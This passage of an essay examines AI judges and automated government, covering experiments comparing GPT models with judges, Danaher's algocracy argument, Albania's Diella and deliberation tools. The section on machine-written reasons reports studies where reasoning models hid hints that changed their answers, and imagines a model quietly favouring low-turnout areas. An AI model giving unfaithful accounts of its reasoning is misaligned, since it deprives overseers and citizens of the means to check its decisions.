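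| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The largest disagreement is in the first row. Most judges reversed the conviction of the sympathetic man despite the precedent, and GPT-4o never did. But GPT-4o did not always follow precedent either. In the lower rows, it upheld about three quarters of the convictions that the precedent gave it a reason to reverse, and Posner and Saran suspect it was biased towards upholding. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from them.

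There were only 31 judges, about eight for each version. Three of them voted to reverse although their explanations suggested that they meant to uphold the conviction. The judges had only an hour, but three such mistakes could noticeably affect the results in so small a sample. GPT-4o made no mistake of this kind, but running one model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 judges.

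The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case. A woman suffered severe injuries in a car crash, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The judge had to choose between Kansas law, which would limit the award to $250,000, and Nebraska law, which would allow all of it. If the court was in Wyoming, a firm rule required the law of the state where the crash happened, while in South Dakota a looser standard pointed to the state where both people lived. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time.

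The judges were not choosing at random, although their result was close enough to a coin toss to be alarming in a real court with $500,000 at stake. Only 31% of them applied the Kansas limit, though it was the correct answer for 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The judges strayed further from the expected answer under the loose standard than under the firm rule, and the standard arguably allowed them to choose either state's law. Some of their "errors" may therefore have been legitimate uses of discretion, though others were plain mistakes, such as being wrong about where the woman lived.

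These experiments are good evidence that recent models can apply law to a case file more consistently than judges working under time pressure, but they don't settle who judged better. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably worse than the judges, because it decided like students and few people would prefer students to professional judges. This inference is weak because students would be worse at running a trial or telling when a witness is lying, but could still be better at a written exercise much like those they do in law school.

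The results also don't show that the human judges gave defendants more recognition respect. The war crimes judges favoured the man who expressed regret, which is closer to appraisal respect. The man who mocked the tribunal had an equal claim to recognition respect. A judge who lets a defendant's charm affect the verdict may be failing to give less charming defendants the recognition respect they are owed.

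The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. This matters for a test the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). Volokh argued that if software could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and were secure against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgement lay behind its opinions. Paar (2026) maintains that AI lacks the abilities judging requires, including the ability to justify a decision with reasons, but Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear, accurate and well written in every case. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence for an AI judge, because they read the opinions themselves and did not hold the kind of competition Volokh describes.

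One objection to Volokh's test is that a persuasive opinion may not reveal why the system decided as it did. The war crimes experiment suggests that human judges' opinions may not reveal their reasons either. But a human judge who hides her reasons is doing something wrong, and her colleagues can press her about it. Posner and Saran think a democracy would find it hard to accept an AI judge that decided on moral grounds but presented its decisions as purely legal.

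### Mercy and the refusal to apply a law

Judges and juries sometimes consider both what a law requires and whether to apply it. Equity, in Aristotle's sense, corrects a law whose general wording produces a bad result in a case the lawmaker did not foresee. Mercy means punishing someone less than they deserve. In jury nullification, jurors acquit someone they believe broke the law because they think the law or the punishment is unjust.

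In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. They connect this to their earlier argument because a judge who could be in the defendant's place is more likely to be merciful.

Whether they are right depends on what mercy is. Suppose the burglar's mother is dying, and a good judge would suspend his sentence so that he can care for her. By assumption, the AI system always matches the good judge, so it suspends his sentence too. If mercy is only the lighter punishment, he has received it. If mercy also requires fellow feeling, a system without feelings cannot show it, but then the burglar is missing only the judge's sympathy, and he might not care much about that while he is at home with his mother.

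Actual systems may not match a good judge in such cases. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Its opinions often noted the defendant's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide like a legal realist, who thinks judges may depart from the rules for moral or practical reasons, it still upheld the sympathetic man's conviction every time. But two of Meta's Llama 4 models avoided the limit on damages in the car crash case, much as the judges did. Language models can therefore depart from the law for the sake of justice, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never did so in that experiment.

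Nullification is a harder case, because no law authorises it. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who claims that in a free society, every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. For example, the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished people who helped others escape from slavery. Some northern juries refused to convict them, whereas a system that always applied the law correctly would have convicted them all.

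Juries have also used nullification for terrible ends. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two men of murdering Emmett Till, a black 14-year-old, and the men soon admitted to a magazine that they had killed him. A system that followed the evidence and the law might have convicted them. Whether nullification leads to a just verdict depends on the jurors' morals, so removing it would prevent some of the worst verdicts as well as some of the best.

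This doesn't mean that anyone should build an AI judge that nullifies bad laws. A jury that refuses to convict changes the result of one trial, and the next jury may disagree. If every court used the same AI judge, its refusal to convict would in effect repeal the law, although nobody had elected the AI. Nullification seems tolerable partly because the power is divided among many people who each use it rarely. A court system could use AI for most criminal cases and still let defendants ask for a jury, which would preserve the power to nullify at a much lower cost than keeping a human judge for every case.

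### If an AI system could be a moral agent

Susienka considers the objection that her argument depends on assuming that AI systems are not agents. She accepts that many are agents in a basic sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she denies that they can take moral responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness, emotions and human vulnerability.

To support this, she cites the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who list several abilities that moral judgement might require. One is wide reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about cases, in the light of background theories, until they fit together. The others are moral imagination, the ability to perceive facts as moral considerations, and the ability to have moral experiences that feel a certain way. Having such experiences requires consciousness. Language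 models already produce text that seems to show reflective equilibrium and moral imagination, though philosophers disagree about whether the models have these abilities.

Peter Quinlan, the chief justice of Western Australia, has also emphasised consciousness, concluding that the absence of conscious experience could make law "inhuman" (Neilson, 2026, *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*). Nobody can directly observe a human judge's experience, but defendants can reasonably assume that she knows what fear and shame are like, because she has a body and brain like theirs. They have no comparable reason to assume this about software.

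If an AI system became a moral agent, the fourth step of Susienka's argument would fail. She also argues that such an agent would still lack the obligations people have to one another because of their relationships, but this is less convincing. By her own account, a judge's duties to a defendant come from the judge's role. A judge who has never met the burglar acquires those duties when she takes his case, and it is unclear why an AI system that was a moral agent couldn't acquire them in the same way.

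Perhaps an AI judge would lack a shared human life, with the same exposure to illness, poverty and prison as the people it judges. But that brings Susienka's argument close to role-reversibility, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition that anyone who judges must also be open to judgment. Role-reversibility is the more durable argument, because an AI system could be wise and conscientious without being open to punishment by the courts it served. It would meet the condition only if it could stand trial and had something to lose.

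### Judges who have no time

The judge in the first court had time to listen to the burglar, but many judges don't have that time. A judge with 80 minor cases to hear in a six-hour day has four and a half minutes for each. AI may be making this worse, since language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts and tribunals (Boughey 2026, *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

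A judge in this position may learn little more about a defendant than his name and offence. By Susienka's standard, the judge fails him if she treats his sentence as paperwork. Susienka's argument therefore counts against some of what human courts already do, and a fair test would compare an AI system with these courts as well as with an ideal judge. The experiments can't help with this comparison because they measured what judges decided, not whether the judges felt the weight of deciding.

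A judge who neglects a duty is still different from a system that never had one. The hurried judge can stop when something about a case troubles her and give that defendant half an hour. If she doesn't, he has been wronged by someone who could have done better, and he can say so on appeal. This difference has some value, but perhaps not much to a man who has just gone to prison after a four-minute hearing.

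Some defendants would do better without a human judge. Being sentenced by someone who despises you is a worse failure of recognition than being sentenced by software. Susienka accepts that people who expect bias might prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't want to stop them. In November 2026 Zoe McCallum went further in an essay entitled *I would rather be judged by a robot*. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, summarises her case as being that AI has thorough knowledge of the law, is not affected by the time of day and is less biased than people. Downes replies that people sense subtle differences between situations that they can't put into words. That may be true, but a feeling that a judge can't explain could be either insight or prejudice, and the defendant has no way to argue against it.

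Courts can give some of their work to AI and leave the rest to human judges. A paper co-written by John Howard of the District of Columbia's highest court proposes a way to identify the parts that AI could do without violating due process (summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging*, 2026). Posner and Saran imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes that need only a mechanical application of rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

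Susienka's argument is compatible with this because it concerns decisions that can change a person's life. If 60 of the judge's 80 cases were parking fines and software decided them, she would have 18 minutes for each of the other 20 defendants, who would be more likely to get the attention Susienka thinks they deserve. But the court could also respond by employing a quarter as many judges, and each defendant would again get four and a half minutes.

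## Automated politics and the part citizens play in it

Governments could automate the making of laws even if human judges still applied them. Software that sentences burglars takes decisions away from judges, but software that set how severely the law should punish burglary would take a decision away from citizens, who elect the legislature, argue with it and can vote it out. Danaher's worry about government applies to most citizens only when lawmaking is automated.

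### A referendum that nobody holds

Suppose a town of 100,000 voters is about to hold a referendum on closing its main street to cars. A model that uses surveys, shopping records and social media posts has correctly predicted the results of 199 of the last 200 local referendums. It predicts that the closure will win, so the council cancels the vote and closes the street.

Whether the town has lost much depends on the purpose of political deliberation, in which people learn about a public question, argue about it and settle it. On the instrumental view, deliberation is a means to good decisions, because argument brings out facts that officials missed, such as how often ambulances use the main street, and a vote pools what many people know. On the constitutive view, deliberation is also part of what makes a decision the citizens' own, so a decision reached without it isn't theirs, even if they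 would have chosen the same thing.

Someone who holds only the instrumental view will find it hard to object to the council. Suppose voters choose the better option 70% of the time. The model's answer differs from theirs in one referendum out of 200, so a town that follows it will choose the better option between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time and save the cost of a vote. A machine that predicted which option would work out better, without using voters' opinions, might be right 80% of the time. On this view, the town should prefer that machine to both the model and the vote.

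But the instrumental view gives a reason to worry about the tenth cancelled referendum. The model learned from people who expected to vote and therefore had some reason to think about the question. If they stop expecting to vote, fewer of them will bother to find out what a closure would do to the shops, and the model will be predicting less informed opinions. If its predictions also become less accurate, nobody will notice, because there will be no result to compare them with.

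On the constitutive view, the first cancellation is already a serious loss. A man who correctly predicts that his wife will agree to sell their house still can't sign the contract for her. Similarly, the town hasn't made a decision just because the council knows what it would have decided. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) supports the related idea that public decisions get their public character from a shared practice of working out what the public interest is. Opaque models can't be fully part of such a practice. Privatisation arguably detaches decisions from the public too, so the problem is not limited to software.

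Cancelling the vote took away opponents' chance to change the result by persuading other people. A sceptic could reply that no individual lost anything worth having. If the closure would have won by 4,000 votes, no single voter could have changed the result, but an opponent who persuaded 2,001 people to switch sides would have. The model's prediction that nobody would succeed may have been correct, but citizens who made their case and lost the vote would still have taken part in the decision.

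### The algocracy argument

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher defends a mixture of the two views about legitimacy, the property that gives a public authority the right to make binding decisions. He thinks that results and procedure both matter, and that one sometimes has to be traded against the other. If only results counted, he reasons, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. But judging by procedure alone would make a respectful process acceptable even when it clearly led to a bad decision.

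Danaher takes the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh and uses it for governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in it. Aneesh contrasted it with markets, where prices provide the structure, and bureaucracies, where laws do. An algocracy may still employ many officials, and Danaher does not use the term as an insult.

He modelled his argument on one that the philosopher David Estlund had set out about "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable:

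1. There are standards for judging political decisions that don't depend on how anyone made them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in that group.

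Estlund presents this as a threat, not a recommendation. Anyone who thinks only results confer legitimacy seems forced to accept it. He resists it by requiring that a procedure also be justifiable to the people it governs, with reasons they can understand. If an expert knows that a policy is right but can't explain why to everyone else, her knowledge doesn't entitle her to rule them.

Danaher observes that the same temptation exists with software. A government may adopt a system because it gets better results than people do, and the system may be even harder to understand than an expert. His own argument is shorter:

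1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

Danaher uses the example of Amazon, which stores goods in some of its warehouses wherever a shelf has room, so a novel may sit beside a toaster. The workers know the system is meant to save space, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them. Danaher fears that public decision-making could reach the same condition through a series of individually sensible steps.

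The warehouse example also shows how much understanding he thinks citizens need. The workers' general grasp of the purpose would not be enough in politics, because a state that coerces people while treating them as moral equals must let them scrutinise the factors behind its decisions. Citizens needn't follow every line of code, but he thinks even this moderate level of understanding is hard to reach, because companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine-learning systems produce rules that nobody wrote, and each program depends on many others.

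The argument's first premise is probably its weakest, because it doesn't specify who has to understand the procedure. If every citizen must, then hardly any modern government is legitimate, since few voters could assess a central bank's model of inflation. Danaher answers that our present reliance on experts is an uneasy compromise, which we should overcome if we can. But a nurse who can't assess the central bank's model can still follow a debate about it between economists, and vote for the party whose economists convinced her. These experts don't rule her, because they compete for her support. This suggests a middle position, in which comprehension requires that independent people can examine a system and publicly dispute what it does. Secret software fails this test, though a published model that several universities have examined in detail might pass.

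The cancelled referendum fails the participation requirement under any interpretation. It may do better on comprehension, because anyone can understand the reason "most of you would have voted for it", though Danaher would presumably want people to know more about how the model reached that conclusion. Even a perfectly transparent model would leave citizens with no part in the decision, so making a system explainable satisfies only the comprehension requirement.

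### Why not simply resist?

The writer Evgeny Morozov urged citizens to politicise such systems and sabotage them. Danaher thinks this would be difficult, because data-collecting technology is everywhere and people have largely stopped noticing it. His main objection, though, is moral. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed revenue office would miss, and the recovered tax pays for public services. Algorithms might also be fairer than officials. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky suggests that automated profiling could protect minorities from officials' implicit bias, and that members of a privileged majority may dislike it because they can no longer rely on officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since designers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful designers could reduce them. On his mixed view, these benefits count towards legitimacy, so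 a government that dismantled every opaque system might become less legitimate overall.

He therefore looks for ways to keep the systems and restore people's part in them, and finds problems with all four that he considers.

The most familiar safeguard is human review of automated decisions, which European law already required in some cases when he wrote. But a reviewer can't assess a system whose workings nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable systems, experts would still have to explain them to courts and citizens, who would rarely feel confident enough to disagree, so the threat would become rule by experts instead of rule by algorithm.

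Another remedy is cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or implants that help people reason better. Danaher proposed this in 2013 as a way to make public decisions more legitimate. He now objects that modest enhancement might narrow the gap between ordinary citizens and experts, but would raise people at most to about the level of the cleverest humans, who can't follow a system that sorts billions of data points either.

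Some technologists instead want citizens to monitor the state, a practice they call "sousveillance", or watching from below. A woman who films her interview at a benefits office can prove what the official said. But if software made the decision, her recording won't show why. Danaher objects that sousveillance gives citizens data but not the understanding they lack.

That leaves personal AI assistants, which could analyse the state's algorithms on each citizen's behalf. Danaher doubts that individuals could get as much out of data as governments and companies do, and points out that citizens would depend on whoever built their assistants. He also draws on chess, where teams of humans and computers were then the best players, but strong human players were often poor partners because they second-guessed the machine. If the best partners defer to the machine, assistants might make citizens more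 passive. He considers merging human minds with the software too, but calls this fanciful and wonders whether individual moral agents would survive it.

Of the four, the assistants have changed most since 2016. Anyone can now ask a language model to explain a 300-page bill, find the clause that affects her pension and draft a letter to her representative, without needing her own data or any programming skill. Danaher's worry about deference still applies, and so does his worry about dependence, because a few companies supply the best models. But the chess comparison is misleading in one respect. A chess team has a fixed aim, to win, so a human who disagrees with a much stronger program is usually wrong. A citizen may disagree with her assistant about what the pension system ought to achieve, and the assistant's skill is not a similar reason to think it is right about that.

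Danaher ends by suggesting that review and enhancement might be combined. The law could limit governments to systems that the most capable humans can understand, and enhancement could bring everyone else up to that level. He is pessimistic about achieving this in time. A less demanding version would combine the same legal limit with competing experts and assistants from different suppliers. It would give citizens ways to find out when something was wrong, though it would not give every citizen the conscious understanding Danaher wants.

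### Is opacity itself the problem?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, accepts the common intuition that rule by an algorithm would be illegitimate but rejects Danaher's explanation. He argues that opacity removes legitimacy only because it leads to further violations of what the public is owed. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by those obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards that condemn opaque human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that opponents of algocracy need new arguments.

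One possible example is a minister who closes a hospital and refuses to say why. Her secrecy is objectionable because she owes her constituents an account of what she does with their money, and because they can't challenge a decision whose basis she conceals. If software closed the hospital, it would conceal nothing because it owed nobody an account, so it would be odd to accuse it of evading questions.

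This objection works well against treating an algorithm as an unusually secretive politician, but less well against the systems governments use today, because people and institutions with obligations chose to use them. If the health ministry lets software decide which hospitals to close, the ministry still owes patients an explanation, and choosing software that can't provide one may itself violate that obligation. Courts have reasoned similarly. *The contractual vacuum* (2026) describes a Dutch case in which a court in The Hague found that a system for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to private life because the interference was not transparent and foreseeable enough. The court was judging the state's legal framework, so it didn't have to decide what an algorithm owes anyone. Buying a system from a company doesn't remove the obligation either, because the public authority remains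 formally responsible even when the company holds the information needed to review a decision.

Volkov's objection matters more in the case he asks about, a political system in which an algorithm oversees governance. If no minister remained who could have done otherwise, there might be nobody to accuse of breaking an obligation, but citizens would still have no say in the laws they live under. The constitutive view can explain what is wrong with this without mentioning opacity or a broken obligation. This suggests that participation is the stronger half of Danaher's first premise.

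Volkov's approach also explains the referendum case, where the violation is that the council took away a vote it owed the residents. The model's opacity matters little there. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy about it. The council's case shows why that philosophy is needed, since a technical audit of the model might find nothing wrong.

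### Sætra's magical decision box

A defender of the council could go further and say that citizens don't need a say in most policies. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks readers to imagine that a society finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin, which takes goals and constraints and returns policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies achieve the goals significantly better than policies designed by human experts, but nobody can work out how the box reasons. Should the society use it?

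Sætra argues from three premises that AI should find and enact policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. The first is that policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and that finding these values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that society should implement the policies that are best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in these areas. This last premise is an assumption about the future, and Sætra says that until it comes true his argument can be considered "null and void".

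He then considers five objections. Two are that people may need to take part in politics to live well, and that they may not accept a government in which they take no part. Sætra replies that most people take little part in politics now, and that under his system they would debate the goals of their society, which are easier to understand than the details of tax law. Everyone would be equally excluded from the details. He thinks participation could even increase, and cites the WeBuildAI project, in which the people affected by a food donation service helped design the algorithm that ran it. The service became more efficient, and people saw its decisions as fairer.

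Another objection is that machines can't be moral agents and so shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra thinks this objection is too broad, because it would also rule out automatic braking in cars. But some human must be responsible, which leads to the objection about accountability. He suggests holding the system's producers liable, or creating a human council to direct and supervise it.

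Sætra disagrees with Danaher about transparency. He argues that politicians already rely on economists whose calculations they can't follow, and judge a tax reform by its effects. People could judge an AI system the same way. Danaher had said that a fault in existing government doesn't justify a worse version of that fault. Sætra answers that he isn't describing an ideal, and that a system that improved efficiency and changed nothing else would be worth having.

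A city can judge traffic lights by their results because it can see within a month whether queues got shorter. Results are a poor guide to a pension reform, whose effects take 40 years to appear and can't be compared with what would have happened without it. Decisions that are hard to judge by results are also the ones over which people most want political control.

The separation between values and policies is even harder to maintain. Suppose a lower speed limit would save two lives a year and add 600,000 hours a year to drivers' journeys. Citizens have told the box to value both safety and convenience, but that doesn't settle whether it should lower the limit. It should do so only if a life is worth more than 300,000 hours of other people's time. Citizens could set this figure themselves, but they would also have to set figures for noise against jobs, present patients against future ones,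 and thousands of other conflicts. That would restore much of the politics Sætra wants to hand over. The box could instead infer the figures from how people have behaved before, but then, like the council's model, it would be predicting what people would say rather than asking them.

People also discover what they value by arguing about particular policies. A voter may sincerely support "efficient health care" until she learns that it means closing the hospital where her children were born. She may never revise that goal if she never hears about the policy.

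The council was probably wrong by Sætra's own conditions. Whether a street should be for cars or for people is partly a question of what kind of town the residents want, and he leaves that part of politics to them. His case would be much stronger if the referendum had been about which of two drainage systems to install. He also requires backup arrangements and human control in case the system fails, which assumes that the people who run the state could still refuse to carry out the system's decisions.

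Sætra was testing an extreme position, and he later gave more weight to the opposing view. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that if human involvement in politics is important, it may need new and stronger defences. He also warns that careless talk of "democratic" AI can dilute the idea of democracy.

### Reasons written by a machine

Unlike the decision box, a language model can give reasons for its recommendations. If a ministry asks one which rural hospitals to close, the model can produce ten clear pages on patient numbers, staffing and travel times. Even a clear explanation like this meets Danaher's requirement that citizens be able to scrutinise the factors behind a decision only if the factors it cites actually produced the recommendation.

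Experiments show that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In most cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that a hint had changed it. These models are now old, so the percentages may have changed. But a more capable model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves a reader less to check.

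One response is that citizens don't need to know how a decision was really made. Legislators also vote for reasons they don't disclose, such as a promise to a donor, and people judge a law by whether the public case for it holds up. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) proposes such a standard, under which those who use an algorithm must be able to justify it by public reason, or roughly, by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Having to justify each system makes them state its goals fully, and can reveal problems that a legislature didn't foresee when it passed a general law. Under this standard, the ministry has to defend the closures itself and can use the model's text only as a draft of that defence.

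That is often good enough for a single decision. If the model recommends closing a hospital because it treats only 40 patients a week, the local newspaper can check the number, and a doctor can point out that the nearest alternative is 90 minutes away in winter. If the argument is still sound after these checks, what happened inside the model hardly matters.

When one model influences many decisions, its written reasons can fail to reveal a pattern across them. Suppose it recommends closing 100 hospitals over ten years, gives a respectable reason each time, and tends to choose places where few people vote. No single reason would reveal this, so a citizen could read every page and still not understand how her government makes decisions. Someone would have to compare the recommendations with one another, or change a detail such as turnout and see whether the advice changed. Written reasons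 therefore satisfy only part of the comprehension requirement, and independent testing has to supply the rest. Asking the model for the best case for keeping each hospital open would also help. If that case were just as persuasive, the original reasons would have given the ministry little evidence about which choice was right.

### Albania's AI minister

The best-known attempt to give software political office is in Albania. In January 2025 the government launched a chatbot called Diella to help people use its online services. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama put it in charge of overseeing all public procurement and promised tenders free from corruption, since software can't take bribes or fear threats. A week later the avatar addressed parliament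 from a large screen.

There is little sign that Diella, Albania's AI minister, has decided anything. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still a chatbot working within set limits, and quoted an IT expert who said there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Rama expected it to help evaluate tenders eventually, and that the government had not fully explained how. Charter 97 reported a more favourable assessment from experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who in December 2025 credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with later reports that its work on tenders had yet to begin, so it is weak evidence that Diella has improved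 anything.

In December 2025 a court placed senior officials of the agency that developed Diella, Albania's AI minister, under measures including house arrest. Prosecutors accuse officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, though IntelliNews reported that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders and that nobody had been indicted. The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses has sued, saying she had agreed only to a chatbot. The government rejects her claim. On the anniversary of Diella's appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony of an anti-corruption minister whose makers were under investigation for corruption. Prime Minister Edi Rama told the UN General Assembly that month that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable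 (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

A working Diella would replace officials' discretion, and there is a reasonable case for that where officials take bribes. It would replace little deliberation by citizens, who never chose the winners of road-building contracts. The title of minister is the problem, because a minister in a parliamentary system has to answer questions and can lose her job, and parliament can't get an answer from an avatar that reads a script. A member of parliament who wants to know why a contract went to a particular firm has to ask Rama or the agency. If calling the software a minister makes that less obvious, the state has become less accountable, whether or not contracts are awarded more honestly.

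### Laws that language models draft

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He told the Associated Press that his colleagues would never have put the bill to a vote if they had known.

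The councillors' deliberation may not have suffered. The text was short, its subject was simple, and they could have changed it. Politicians also often vote on bills that staff or lobbyists wrote, and Rosário had supplied the moral idea that victims of theft shouldn't pay for it. But he withheld information that might have made his colleagues read more carefully.

Machine drafting becomes more worrying when speed is the aim. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would help write and amend its laws, and officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Citizens there have little say over legislation, so the plan mainly affects officials. The United States is a better test of how machine drafting affects citizens. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer wanted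 rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect.

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before making it final. A lorry driver who explains why a new rest requirement would leave him stranded on a motorway is playing a small part in lawmaking. Drafting rules faster need not affect this, and might leave officials more time to read what he wrote. But an agency that can produce 50 proposals in the time it once took to produce five may overwhelm the people who want to respond. If it then used software to summarise the comments and write the replies, it could complete every step the law requires without any official considering what the driver said.

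### Machines that help citizens deliberate

The "Habermas Machine", built by researchers at Google DeepMind, is meant to help citizens reach a common position. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose idea of a free and equal discussion Danaher uses to illustrate the procedural side of legitimacy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statement. The members criticised it, and the machine wrote a revised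 version.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms while reflecting the majority's position. The comparison is limited because the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement also does not show that a group has reached a good answer, because people can agree on a mistake or on a statement too vague to reject.

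The simulated election inside this system resembles the cancelled referendum, since software predicts people's votes and acts on the prediction. But here participants see the resulting statement, say what is wrong with it and can refuse to endorse it, so the prediction starts their deliberation instead of ending it. A defender of the constitutive view could still object that the participants never argued with one another. Each of them wrote to a machine that controlled how the others' views were presented. Hearing a 16-year-old explain why she wants to vote might soften a man's view in a way that reading a polished paragraph would not.

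Later projects have worked on a larger scale. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, more than any town meeting could have heard, took part in an online consultation about the area's next 25 years. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and voted on one another's suggestions more than a million times. Residents wrote and judged the proposals themselves, while AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort the results, which would have been exhausting for a team of officials to read. The results were only advice, and local leaders could ignore them.

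These uses widen deliberation because more people can put forward reasons and the people affected can reject what the software produces. The council's model allowed neither, although it might have used the same technology. The council could have published the model's prediction a month before the referendum, along with the strongest arguments on both sides, and then let the town vote. Some residents might have stayed at home because the result seemed certain, but opponents of the closure would have known how many people they had to persuade.

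## Officials' power to refuse an order

Perhaps officials have little moral agency for software to take away, because bureaucracy had already removed it long before computers. Government offices train people to apply rules they didn't write and carry out decisions they may dislike. It isn't obvious what anyone loses when software replaces an official who has spent 30 years learning to follow rules mechanically.

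### The obedient official

Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic account of bureaucracy, thought an office works best when its staff keep love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their decisions. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he allowed a civil servant to protest against an order that seemed wrong. But if his superior insisted, the civil servant's honour lay in carrying it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. The political leader took personal responsibility for the order.

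There is a good case for this arrangement when voters can remove the leader. A tax inspector who thinks inheritance tax is theft should still collect it, because nobody elected her to abolish it.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt worried about officials giving up responsibility that nobody else takes on. She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", and argued in *On Violence* (1970) that it could be the most tyrannical government of all, because no one can answer for what it does. For example, a man who has lost his pension might visit five offices and find no one who can answer for the loss, because each official correctly applied a rule.

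Arendt's best-known example of an obedient official is Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to ghettos and death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he said that he had followed orders and the law. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Arendt concluded that he had never seriously considered what he was doing from anyone else's point of view. She thought he had the capacity for moral judgement but did not exercise it. She did not think this excused him, because she wrote that obedience and support are the same in politics.

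Historians have since found evidence against Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, Bettina Stangneth drew on conversations that a journalist recorded with him in Argentina in the 1950s, in which Eichmann boasted about his work and regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews. He now looks more like a committed antisemite who pretended to be a dutiful clerk when he was on trial for his life. Arendt's description may fit the railway officials who scheduled the deportation trains better than it fits him.

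The psychologist Stanley Milgram began testing obedience at Yale in the same year as the trial. An experimenter told participants to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied the situation, and counted how many people continued to the highest level, 450 volts:

| Situation | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
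|---|---|
| Participant gives the shocks, experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 |
| Participant does a secondary task while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two other people giving the shocks refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 of 20 |

The second row is the most relevant to government offices, where most people contribute one small step to a decision. The third row suggests that when some people refuse, others become more likely to refuse too.

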